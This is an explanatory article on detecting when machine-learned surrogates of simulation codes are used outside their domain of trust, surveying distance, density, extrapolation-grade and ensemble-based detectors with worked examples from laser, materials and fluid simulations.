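# Detecting when a machine-learned surrogate of a simulation code is used outside the domain where it can be trusted

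## What a surrogate is and what it means to leave its domain

A surrogate is a machine-learned model that imitates a slow simulation code and returns an answer in a small fraction of the time. Engineers and scientists use surrogates when a task needs thousands or millions of runs of the code, as searching for the best design often does. A surrogate is accurate for only some inputs, but it produces an answer for all of them.

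In *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*, Verrinder and Markham (2026) trained a small neural network as a surrogate for Harold, a commercial program that simulates semiconductor lasers. The network takes twelve properties of the laser's layers, such as thickness and doping, and predicts six measures of performance. In all the training designs, the waveguide, the part of the stack that guides the light, was at most 500 nanometres thick. Verrinder and Markham then took one good design with an 80-nanometre waveguide and thickened the waveguide to 1,000 nanometres, running both Harold and the surrogate. Past 500 nanometres, the surrogate's predictions diverged from Harold's. For internal loss, a measure of how much light the device wastes in its own cavity, the surrogate got even the direction of the trend wrong.

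### Simulation codes and surrogates

A simulation code turns a description of a system into a prediction of its behaviour, usually by solving physical equations numerically. Fluid dynamics codes predict how air or water moves, and finite-element codes predict stress in a solid part. The solver divides space into a grid and, if the system changes over time, divides time into steps. Accurate predictions require a fine grid. Each time step depends on the result of the previous one, and nonlinear equations require repeated calculations until the answer converges. The solver must repeat all this work for every new input.

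Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, treat simulators of every kind as mappings from inputs to outputs, and a surrogate as a data-driven emulator of such a mapping. To build one in the laser study, Verrinder and Markham set a lower and an upper limit for each of the twelve inputs and spread 5,000 designs evenly between the limits. They ran Harold on each design; one run crashed, which left 4,999 input-output pairs. A training algorithm used 3,499 of these pairs to adjust the network's weights, reducing the squared difference between the network's outputs and Harold's. They used another 750 pairs to decide when to stop training and the last 750 to test the network.

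Harold takes about 20 seconds per design, and the surrogate takes 0.015 milliseconds. A million designs would take Harold 231 days, while the surrogate evaluated them in about two minutes. But this comparison leaves out the training runs. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) defines the total computation for a surrogate as the training runs, plus fitting the model, plus a small amount for each query. If fitting takes little computation, the surrogate saves time overall once the number of queries exceeds the number of training runs. For the laser, that is about 5,000 queries, which would take Harold 28 hours to run.

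One type of surrogate that appears often in the literature is the machine-learned interatomic potential (MLIP), which predicts the energy of a set of atoms, and the forces on them, from the atoms' positions. It replaces a quantum-mechanical calculation that would be too slow to repeat at every step of a long simulation.

A neural operator maps one function to another, for instance the initial state of a flow to its state some time later. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) trained four neural operators on runs of a rod simulator to predict the curve that a flexible robot takes when its tendons pull on it.

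None of these models gives a warning by default. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the company's PhysicsNeMo software, describes a surrogate trained on one style of car body. For a different style, the surrogate returns a pressure field that has a much larger error but looks as plausible as an accurate one.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

In the laser example, the input was unlike the training data and the prediction was wrong. Much of the confusion in the field comes from treating these two separate facts as one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them for image classifiers. Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the training data, but whether the prediction is wrong also depends on the model, so a second network trained on the same images will fail on different ones.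 There are therefore four possible cases, since an input can be in or out of distribution and the prediction can be right or wrong in either case.

In the ordinary case, the input is familiar and the surrogate's prediction is right. The laser surrogate's average error was between 0.19 and 1.92 per cent, depending on which of the six outputs it predicted, on the 750 test designs, which came from the same ranges as the training designs.

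**Unfamiliar and wrong** is the waveguide thicker than 500 nanometres.

A surrogate can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs more often than one might expect. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (Fernández-García, Modestino and Maldonado, 2026) tested a reactor model with its inputs moved beyond their training ranges one at a time, sampling values up to two range-widths above the maximum. The average error inside the ranges was about 1 per cent. It grew by a factor of only 1.16 when temperature was out of range, but by a factor of 27.7 when the overpotential (the extra voltage that drives the reaction at the electrode) was out of range.

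The two excursions are equally long relative to the training data. The physics explains the difference, because the reaction rate depends exponentially on overpotential divided by temperature. At 300 kelvin, the exponential factor is about 330 at 0.3 volts, the edge of the training range, and about 36 million at 0.9 volts. Raising the temperature makes this factor smaller. This network learned from the governing equations rather than from solver runs, and a surrogate trained on runs might extrapolate less well.

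A surrogate's errors are most likely to do harm when the input seems familiar. Verrinder and Markham used their surrogate to screen a million designs, all within the training ranges, for low internal loss and low threshold current, the current at which the laser begins to lase. They then ran the 37 best through Harold. The average error in threshold current had risen from 1.92 to 3.39 per cent, and one design was off by 26.5 per cent. They suggest this is probably because the winning designs lie near the edges of the ranges, where training points are scarce. A box with twelve dimensions has 4,096 corners, more than the number of training designs, so being within the ranges is only weak evidence that a design resembles the training data.

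*Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions* (2026) gives a clearer example, a surrogate that predicts how chaotic a system's motion will be. Its errors concentrate in thin filaments along the border between regular and chaotic motion, inside the region that the training points cover. Adding terms to the model shrinks the errors but doesn't move them. Averages hide such failures. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026), the worst errors were ten times the error in the mean field.

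Guérin and colleagues point out that a monitor based only on familiarity rejects good answers to unfamiliar inputs, which makes the model less available, and accepts bad answers to familiar inputs, which makes the system less safe.

Another problem with familiarity is that it depends on how one describes the input. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) removed every compound containing a given element from a database of quantum-mechanical results, trained models on the rest, and predicted the formation energies of the missing compounds, repeating this for many elements. Their best model scored above 0.95 on R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect prediction, in 85 per cent of these tasks. The main failures were the tasks that left out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen.

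The model describes elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. An element missing from the training data usually has values close to those of its neighbours, so a compound containing it can resemble the training data even though a chemist would call it new. Li and colleagues found that the test compounds in most of the successful tasks lay in regions that the training data already covered. Many inputs that seem unfamiliar but are predicted correctly may therefore prove familiar when described better.

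Even a sensible measure of distance can predict error only weakly. For a surrogate of laser-driven fusion, *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) reports that error rises only mildly with an input's distance from the nearest training example.

### The domain of trust

The more useful definition therefore starts from error. Write c(x) for the code's output at input x, s(x) for the surrogate's output, and τ for the error that the user can tolerate. The domain of trust is the set of inputs for which

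|s(x) − c(x)| < τ.

An input's resemblance to the training data may help predict whether it is in the set, but it is not part of this condition and so does not decide membership. Chemists and materials scientists use the term "applicability domain" for much the same idea; *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) describes it as the region where one expects a model's predictions to be reliable.

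Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, acknowledge that a model's domain has no unique definition. They label a case as in or out of the domain by its error. Separately, they compute a dissimilarity score from the inputs alone, then test how well the score predicts the label. To count as in the domain, a single case must have an error smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean of the data. This cutoff is lenient, and an engineer would usually require a smaller error.

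A surrogate has a different domain of trust for each output and each tolerance. Take 5 per cent as the tolerance for the 37 winning laser designs. All of them are inside the domain for differential efficiency, where the worst error is 1.21 per cent, and at least one is outside it for threshold current. The domain also changes with the surrogate. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) compares several networks trained on a simulated chemical reaction that starts from random disturbances. Given starting patterns of lines and blobs instead, one network lost little accuracy, while the predictions of others quickly departed from the true solution. (Some of the latter had trouble with the training patterns too.)

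This definition treats the code's output as the truth, but the code can be wrong about the world. A surrogate that matched Harold perfectly could still mislead an engineer, because it would inherit every approximation in Harold. Verrinder and Markham had not yet compared their predictions with real devices, where errors in the simulation and variations in fabrication would add to the surrogate's own error. Detecting when a surrogate has left its domain of trust addresses only the difference between the surrogate and the code, and experiments are needed to close the remaining gap between the code and the world.

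Checking directly whether an input is inside the domain means running the simulation code, which the surrogate is meant to avoid. A detector therefore has to use information that takes less computation to obtain. If it has only unlabelled inputs, it cannot succeed without assumptions about how the surrogate fails.

### Three sources of error

Noise means that the same input gives different outputs on different training runs, and no model can predict the difference. Lack of data means that too few training runs lie near the query to determine the output. Misspecification means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the code exactly, however many training runs are available.

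A deterministic code has no noise, so running it twice on the same car shape gives the same flow field. NVIDIA points out that if a surrogate fits a noise level alongside each prediction, the level fitted to deterministic data reflects whatever the main prediction cannot represent, and is therefore an estimate of misspecification. The data do contain noise if the solver uses random numbers or if the output is an average over a short stretch of simulated time.

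A simple example shows why misspecification needs its own name. If the code computes y = x² for x between −1 and 1 and the surrogate is a straight line, the best fit to evenly spread data is the flat line y = 1/3. This line is off by 1/3 in the middle and by 2/3 at each end. A million more runs of the code would determine the line's height more precisely but would not reduce those errors.

Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, show that standard Bayesian regression underestimates the error in this situation. It expresses uncertainty as a spread of plausible parameter values, which shrinks to zero as data accumulate, while the error remains. They regard misspecification as the main source of uncertainty for surrogates of low-noise calculations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic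 Potentials* (2025) applies the same diagnosis to interatomic potentials.

In practice, lack of data and misspecification can occur together. *Causal Multi-fidelity Surrogate Forward and Inverse Models for ICF Implosions* (2025) describes a fusion surrogate that has difficulty with drives whose temperature peaks above 350 electronvolts. The training set lacked data there, with few such cases. The paper adds that this type of network tends to smooth out sharp transitions, which is closer to misspecification. The distinction matters for detection because a score based on distance from the training data can detect lack of data, but not a model that is too inflexible to match the code even where there are many training points.

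### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each query a score that should rise when the surrogate cannot be trusted. The user sets a threshold, and a score above it raises an alarm. A missed case is a bad prediction that raises no alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of good predictions that raise an alarm. For the laser, each false alarm that sends a query back to Harold adds 20 seconds.

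Six invented cases illustrate the measures. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, A, B and C are good predictions and D, E and F are bad ones.

| Case | Input | Error | Prediction | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | inside training ranges | 1% | good | 0.10 |
| B | inside training ranges | 2% | good | 0.25 |
| C | outside training ranges | 3% | good | 0.60 |
| D | inside training ranges | 9% | bad | 0.40 |
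| E | outside training ranges | 12% | bad | 0.70 |
| F | outside training ranges | 30% | bad | 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.5, cases C, E and F raise alarms. D is missed, and C is a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is one in three. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches D without adding a false alarm. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm on C, but D is still missed. No threshold completely separates the good cases from the bad ones, because C, a good case, scores higher than D, a bad one.

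The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises how well the score ranks bad cases above good ones, without requiring a threshold. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Here, three bad cases (D, E and F) and three good ones (A, B and C) make nine pairs. D scores higher than A and B but not C, and E and F each score higher than all three good cases, so the bad case scores higher in eight pairs. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

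The same detector can also be evaluated on whether it separates inputs outside the training ranges from inputs inside them. C, E and F all score higher than A, B and D, so the AUROC is exactly 1, even though the detector still ranks the bad prediction D below the good prediction C. Many published evaluations test detectors this way. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), for example, computes AUROC from uncertainty scores on in-distribution and out-of-distribution samples. An AUROC therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases counted as bad. Guérin and colleagues warn that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

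Coverage, which applies to error bars instead of alarms, is the share of cases in which the true value, here the code's output, falls inside the bar. For 95 per cent error bars, the target is 0.95. If the surrogate's bars allow for errors of up to 10 per cent in either direction, they contain the true value for A, B, C and D, so coverage is four in six, or 67 per cent. Bars wide enough to include F would raise coverage to 100 per cent but give the user very little information. Coverage is also an average over the cases included. In the table, the 10 per cent bars contain the true value for all three inputs inside the training ranges but for only one of the three outside.

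## Detectors that compare the input with the training data

The detectors in this section need only the training inputs and the query, and never run the simulation code. They all assume that a surrogate's error grows as queries get farther from the training data, but they differ in how they measure that distance.

### Range checks and convex hulls

A range check stores the smallest and largest training value of each input. With d inputs, the query x passes if

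min_k ≤ x_k ≤ max_k for every k from 1 to d.

A range check on d inputs takes 2d comparisons, however large the training set is. For the laser surrogate, it would have raised an alarm as soon as the waveguide passed 500 nanometres. It would also raise few false alarms. A new design drawn in the same way as the 3,499 training designs has a 2 in 3,500 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for any one input, so the chance that it does so for at least one of the twelve inputs is at most 24 in 3,500, or about 0.7 per cent.

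A range check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, two inputs might be the temperature and pressure of a gas in a sealed vessel, which rise and fall together. Suppose both are standardised (rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), their correlation is 0.95, and their training values run from −2 to 2. The point (1.5, −1.5) then passes the check, although a hot gas at low pressure is unlike anything in the training data. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out this weakness in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*. Inside a climate model, their range check did much worse than a detector that follows the shape of the data.

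The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains every training point. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. In the gas example, the band lies close to a narrow diagonal cloud, so (1.5, −1.5) falls outside. A query x* is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the N training points:

x* = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and the λ_i adding up to 1.

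Constructing the hull takes too long when there are many inputs. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) instead check whether suitable weights exist by solving a linear program with one unknown per training point. Each query requires solving a new linear program.

A hull has no holes, so this test misses queries that fall in a gap in the training data. Schultz and colleagues give the example of training points arranged in a circle, where the empty middle counts as inside the hull.

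### The high-dimension objection

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, raise the opposite problem, that with many inputs almost every new point lies outside the hull. They cite a theorem that when points are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions and d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points.

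Real data behaved similarly. Balestriero and colleagues counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images, using subsets of the 512 internal features of an image-recognition network. With ten features, 90 to 95 per cent did, depending on the dataset. With thirty, only 14 per cent did for handwritten digits and at most 1 per cent for two collections of photographs. Because networks classify such images well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a prediction is right. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a simple limiting case in which the input variables outnumber the training points. The hull is then flat, and a new point will almost never lie in it.

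Zeni and colleagues found the same for interatomic potentials. They described each atom's surroundings by their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Every test point was inside the hull when they used two components, but almost none were when they used 10 to 20, even for a cluster of 13 gold atoms that kept the same structure throughout the simulation. They could not discard the extra components, because the potentials were less accurate without them.

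One reply is that data often occupy far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied image classifiers whose last hidden layer has 128 neurons. He trained a second network to compress the 128 activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the hull.

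These results are compatible. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions is one-dimensional, but its hull has as many dimensions as the smallest flat space that contains the curve. Balestriero and colleagues showed that the dimension of that flat space determines how many training points the hull test needs. Bonnasse-Gahot in effect straightens the curve by compressing the data before applying the test. Whether a query is inside the hull therefore depends on the coordinates, which makes hull membership a poor basis for an alarm. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training examples is a better guide to accuracy.

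The reply is also weaker when a surrogate's inputs vary independently. Atoms in a crystal constrain each other's positions, so their descriptors are strongly related, but the laser designs have twelve independent inputs, so their effective dimension is twelve.

### Distance and density

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the mean of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. If μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each input and how the inputs vary together, the squared distance is

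D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

In the gas example, (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both at a squared Euclidean distance of 4.5 from the mean. But the data have a variance of 1.95 along the diagonal on which the inputs rise together, and only 0.05 across it. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 4.5/1.95 = 2.3 for (1.5, 1.5) and 4.5/0.05 = 90 for (1.5, −1.5). If the data follow a normal distribution, about 32 per cent of them lie beyond 2.3, and fewer than one in a billion billion lie beyond 90.

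Once Σ has been inverted, each query takes about d² multiplications, regardless of the number of training points. But the formula represents the data as a single ellipsoid, so it can give low distances to regions with no training data. If the training points are evenly spaced around a circle, their mean is the empty center, which gets a distance of zero, the safest possible score. The same happens halfway between two separate clusters of equal size.

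A kernel density estimate can follow any shape. It places a small bump, or kernel K, on each training point and adds the bumps up:

p(x) = (1 / N hᵈ) × [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − x_N)/h)].

The detector flags an input when p(x) is low. The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. Schultz and colleagues standardise the inputs and use a kernel that falls to zero at distance h, so the middle of the circle has zero density if every training point is farther away than h. In their tests on materials data, low-density queries were generally chemically unlike the training data, and their predictions had larger errors and less reliable error bars. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies the method in online models for 33 materials properties, which label each new prediction as inside or outside the domain.

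Each query requires one kernel evaluation per training point, and the result depends on the kernel width h. A wide kernel hides gaps in the training data that should be flagged, while a narrow one leaves ordinary queries with no training points in range. This trade-off gets worse as inputs are added. With twelve inputs, halving h while keeping the same number of points in range takes 4,096 times as much data. A kernel that falls to zero also cannot rank remote queries, because every query out of range scores zero.

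Zeni and colleagues avoid a fixed bandwidth by finding the k training points nearest to the query and computing the density as

(k − 1) / (N V),

where V is the volume of the sphere that just contains those k points. They choose k separately for each query and calculate V in the estimated number of dimensions that the data occupy, not the number of descriptors. For test points outside the training set, average force error rose as this density fell, which the hull test could not reveal. The exact relationship changed with the material and the model.

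A neural network can also estimate the density of the training data. A normalizing flow does this by learning a transformation between the data and a simple distribution whose density has a known formula. Dirmeier, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection using surjective normalizing flows*, using data from a simulator of human mobility and altering the simulator to produce unfamiliar cases. Each query takes one pass through the network. The flow reliably separated the altered data only when it included surjective layers, which can discard dimensions, rather than reversible layers alone.

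All these scores miss errors where training data are plentiful but the code's output changes abruptly. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) gives the example of "activity cliffs", where two nearly identical molecules have very different properties.

### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data without any examples of bad inputs. A query passes if

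α₁ exp(−g‖x − x₁‖²) + … + α_N exp(−g‖x − x_N‖²) ≥ b.

This is again a sum of bumps, but the bumps have different weights α_i, most of which are zero. The training points with non-zero weights are the support vectors. To find the weights, the algorithm maps the data into a space with many more dimensions and finds the flat surface that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin. Some training points may fall on the wrong side, at a penalty.

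Only the support vectors add to the computation needed for a query. Sanford and colleagues allowed at most one training sample in 10,000 to be a support vector, so with a million samples, each query would require evaluating at most 100 terms. They set the cutoff b to the lowest score of any training sample, so no training sample raises an alarm.

The number g controls how closely the boundary follows the data. If g is small, the bumps are wide and the boundary may enclose regions with no training data. The boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it, as *Automated novelty detection in the WISE survey with one-class support vector machines* (2017) notes in an application to astronomy. The detector is therefore a poor guide to how sparse the data are inside the boundary.

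### Distance inside the network

Each of these scores can also use the surrogate's internal representation of an input in place of the input itself. This representation, or latent vector z(x), is the list of activations in one of the network's layers, often the last before the output. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) uses the average distance to the k nearest training points:

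score(x) = (1/k) × [‖z(x) − z(x₁)‖ + … + ‖z(x) − z(x_k)‖].

Averaging over several neighbours helps keep a single stray training point from making the area around it look well covered. The surrogate already computes z(x) to make its prediction, so the only extra computation is the search through the stored training vectors.

For the reactor surrogate, the distance between standardised inputs is about the same for the harmless excursion in temperature as for the harmful one in overpotential. A latent distance may distinguish them, because training can teach a network which differences between inputs affect the output.

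But if a network discards a difference that does matter, a latent distance cannot detect it. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) describes such a case in GRACE, a family of interatomic potentials that covers much of the periodic table. The last hidden layer has 65 features, all computed from 17 numbers. The arrangement of an atom and seven neighbours has 18 degrees of freedom, so different arrangements can produce identical features. On familiar data, the rank correlation between a distance in this layer and the force error was 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. It was 0.38 for features taken from before the reduction to 17 numbers.

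Another version of the features ranked errors slightly better still, but missed stretched crystals for all six elements tested. When atoms move apart, neighbours pass beyond the distance at which the model includes them, and the features shrink towards zero, which lay inside the broad distribution of training features. Lysogorskiy and colleagues solved this by rescaling the feature vector to a fixed length and adding the logarithm of its original length as a separate feature.

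Distances in another network's latent space can predict a surrogate's errors better than distances in the surrogate's own. *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) reports this for the model EquiformerV2. Distances computed atom by atom also worked better than one distance for the whole system. None of these distances is an error bar, because a given distance does not correspond to a fixed error in energy or force.

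### The extrapolation grade

For interatomic potentials, Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, derived a score from the form of the model. They start with a potential that is linear in its m parameters θ:

E(x) = θ₁b₁(x) + … + θ_m b_m(x).

The functions b₁ to b_m describe the arrangement of the atoms, so each training configuration x gives a row of m numbers, b(x). The method selects the m training rows, called the active set, that form the square matrix A with the largest determinant in absolute value. This value is the volume that the rows span, so the selected rows are the most extreme and varied. The MaxVol algorithm finds them by swapping rows as long as a swap increases the volume.

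The next step expresses the query's row as a combination of the selected rows:

b(x*) = c₁b(x₁) + … + c_m b(x_m), or equivalently c = b(x*)A⁻¹.

The extrapolation grade γ is the largest of the coefficients in absolute value. Replacing row k of A with the query's row multiplies the determinant by c_k, so a grade above 1 means that the query would enlarge the volume. No training row has a grade above 1, because swapping it in would have produced a larger determinant. And since the model is linear, the same coefficients connect the predicted energies:

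E(x*) = c₁E(x₁) + … + c_m E(x_m).

A straight line, whose row is b(x) = (1, x), illustrates the grade. Two points determine the line, say x = 0 and x = 1. The coefficients for any x are then 1 − x and x. At x = 0.5 both are 0.5, so the grade is 0.5 and the prediction is the average of the two known values. At x = 3 they are −2 and 3, so the grade is 3, and an error of 0.1 in the known value at x = 1 becomes an error of 0.3 in the prediction.

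If A⁻¹ is stored, computing the grade takes about m² operations. For nonlinear models, *The MLIP package* (Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues, 2020) replaces the functions b with the derivatives of the energy with respect to each parameter.

The grade does not account for misspecification. If the code computes y = x², the line through the training points at x = 0 and x = 1 predicts 0.5 at the midpoint, where the true value is 0.25. The grade there is still 0.5, lower than at the two training points, where the line is exact.

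The grade has tracked error fairly well on simple materials. Podryabinkin and Shapeev simulated 128 lithium atoms at 300 kelvin. In 95 per cent of the configurations, the force error was between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade, in electronvolts per ångström, so the grade was accurate enough to give the error's order of magnitude.

Users rarely set the threshold at exactly 1. In the lithium simulation, the software ran a quantum-mechanical calculation and retrained the potential each time the grade exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cut the number of calculations from 3,712 to 873 with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 11 cut the number to 397, but the largest force error rose from 0.13 to 0.31. Podryabinkin and Shapeev recommend a value between 2 and 11.

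Novikov and colleagues use two thresholds for the extrapolation grade. The software saves a configuration for later training when its grade exceeds about 2, and stops the simulation when the grade exceeds about 10. They report workable ranges of 1.1 to 5 for saving and 3 to 20 for stopping. *Accelerating global search of adsorbate molecule position using machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2024) uses thresholds of 2.1 and 10. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), still treat a grade above 1 as extrapolation and one above roughly 10 as too extreme to trust even temporarily.

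*Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues, 2022) provides independent support for the grade from tests on copper with a different type of potential. Errors stayed reasonably small up to a grade of about 10, and no structure with a low grade had a large error. A small fraction of the alarms were false.

### Training data of several kinds

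That reliability depends on the training set. In *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained potentials for tungsten on 30 slightly deformed crystals and 30 tiny spheres surrounded by vacuum, two very different kinds of structure. They then tested the grade on crystals with defects, none of which resembled either kind. The grade should have flagged every structure by exceeding 1, but it did so for only 75.4 per cent of the structures and 10 per cent of the individual atoms. With a more uniform training set, it had flagged over 99 per cent of the test structures.

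Crystals and spheres lie far apart in descriptor space, and the volume they span together includes the empty region between them, just as the hull includes gaps in the data. To fix this, Shuang and colleagues divided the training data into clusters and computed a separate grade for each, which detected many more of the new atomic environments.

The share of atoms flagged also depends on the number of functions in the model. On the more uniform training set, it rose from about 5 per cent for the least accurate potentials to about 70 per cent for the most accurate. A model with only 15 functions has few ways to distinguish new atomic surroundings from those in the training data.

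The 2026 grade for GRACE combines several of these ideas. The method groups each element's training atoms into clusters in latent space. A query atom's grade is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, divided by that cluster's cutoff. The cutoff is the median training distance plus three standard deviations, so 2 to 5 per cent of training atoms have a grade above 1. Computing the grade increases the running time by anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

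Lysogorskiy and colleagues tested the grade on SMAX, a dataset with many unusual structures. It flagged 28.9 per cent of the atoms in SMAX for a model trained without that dataset, and 3.0 per cent for a model trained with it. For the model trained without SMAX, the mean force error was 0.123 electronvolts per ångström below the grade's threshold and 8.4 above it, though a few extreme structures account for much of that difference. The grade was less useful near the training data. On a benchmark of fairly familiar materials, discarding the flagged fifth of the structures reduced the average error only from 17.7 to 16.3 millielectronvolts per atom.

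### Guardrails in PhysicsNeMo

PhysicsNeMo includes two detectors of this type, which NVIDIA's *Guardrails* describes as experimental. The geometry guardrail checks a 3D shape, such as a car body, before the surrogate runs. It reduces the shape to 22 numbers, including the position of its centre, the size of its bounding box, its surface area and its moments of inertia. Moving, rotating or rescaling the shape changes these numbers, so the guardrail can catch a car modelled in millimetres instead of metres.

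By default, the software fits a Gaussian mixture, a density made of one or more bell-shaped clusters, to the training shapes. NVIDIA's example uses one cluster, so ranking shapes by density is the same as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance. The software compares the query's score with the scores of the training shapes. In the example, it warns from the 99th percentile and rejects from the 99.9th. With 500 training shapes, a query would have to be more unusual than all of them to be rejected, since exceeding 499 puts it at the 99.8th percentile. A small change that affects the airflow but barely alters the 22 numbers, such as a sharper edge on a spoiler, could pass.

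The embedded guard runs inside the surrogate and, during training, stores the surrogate's latent vector for each shape. For a new shape, it computes the average distance to the ten nearest stored vectors and warns if that average exceeds 1.5 times the 99th percentile of the same measure among the training shapes. NVIDIA describes the embedded guard as more sensitive than the geometry guardrail, which uses a fixed set of shape measurements. NVIDIA recommends using both, because the geometry guardrail can catch a broken mesh or the wrong class of vehicle before the surrogate runs.

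The embedded guard applies a range check to the network's encoding of quantities that describe the whole simulation, such as inlet velocity and air density. It can therefore miss unusual combinations, as in the gas example. GeoTransolver is the only PhysicsNeMo model that supports the guard so far. When a query fails either check, the software prints a warning, but the surrogate still returns its prediction.

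## Detectors that use the model's own uncertainty

Many different surrogates can fit the same training runs. When their predictions for an input differ, at least some of them must be wrong. Agreement suggests that the training data determine the answer. The detectors in this section use the spread of these predictions as their score, which can also serve as an error bar because it has the same units as the output.

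### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process is a surrogate in the form of a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs are related and normally falls with the distance between them. Training keeps only the functions that pass through the code's outputs at the training inputs, or near them if the outputs are noisy. The variance of those functions at a query x* is

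v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*.

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of training inputs, k* is the list of kernel values between the query and each training input, and σ² is the noise variance, which is zero for a deterministic code. The term k(x*, x*) is the prior variance, the uncertainty before training, and the rest is the reduction from the training data. The code's outputs do not appear in the formula, so once the user has fixed the kernel, the variance depends only on where the inputs lie and is another measure of distance from the training data.

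A single training point is enough to show how this measure behaves. With a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, the kernel is exp(−r²/2) at distance r, and the formula gives

v = 1 − exp(−r²).

Suppose the code computes y = x² and the only training run is at x = 0. A Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero then predicts zero everywhere, so its error at distance r from the training run is r².

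| Distance r | Variance | Standard deviation | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |

Beyond about two length scales, the training point has almost no influence on the prediction, so the variance stays close to its prior value. Extra training points can only lower the variance, so more data cannot raise it above that value. A variance threshold of 0.9 can still serve as an alarm, because it flags every query more than about 1.5 length scales from the training point. But the variance is almost the same at distance 3 as at distance 10, where the error bar is a hundred times too small.

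### Deep ensembles

For neural networks, the usual method is to train several of them. The members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture and training data, but each starts from different random weights. For a query, the user runs all K members and takes the mean of their predictions s₁ to s_K as the answer and their standard deviation as the score:

mean = (s₁ + … + s_K) / K

spread² = [(s₁ − mean)² + … + (s_K − mean)²] / (K − 1).

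An ensemble of K networks takes K times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Many users use only five or ten members, which may be too few. Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues found in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) that the spread of predictions kept growing until the ensemble had about 30 members. The spread was then 2 to 2.5 times as large as with four members.

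The spread should increase away from the training data because training forces the members to agree only at the training points. Suppose the code gives 0, 1 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The functions x and x + 0.1x(x − 1)(x − 2) both fit these runs exactly, but they differ by about 0.04 at x = 1.5 and by 6 at x = 5.

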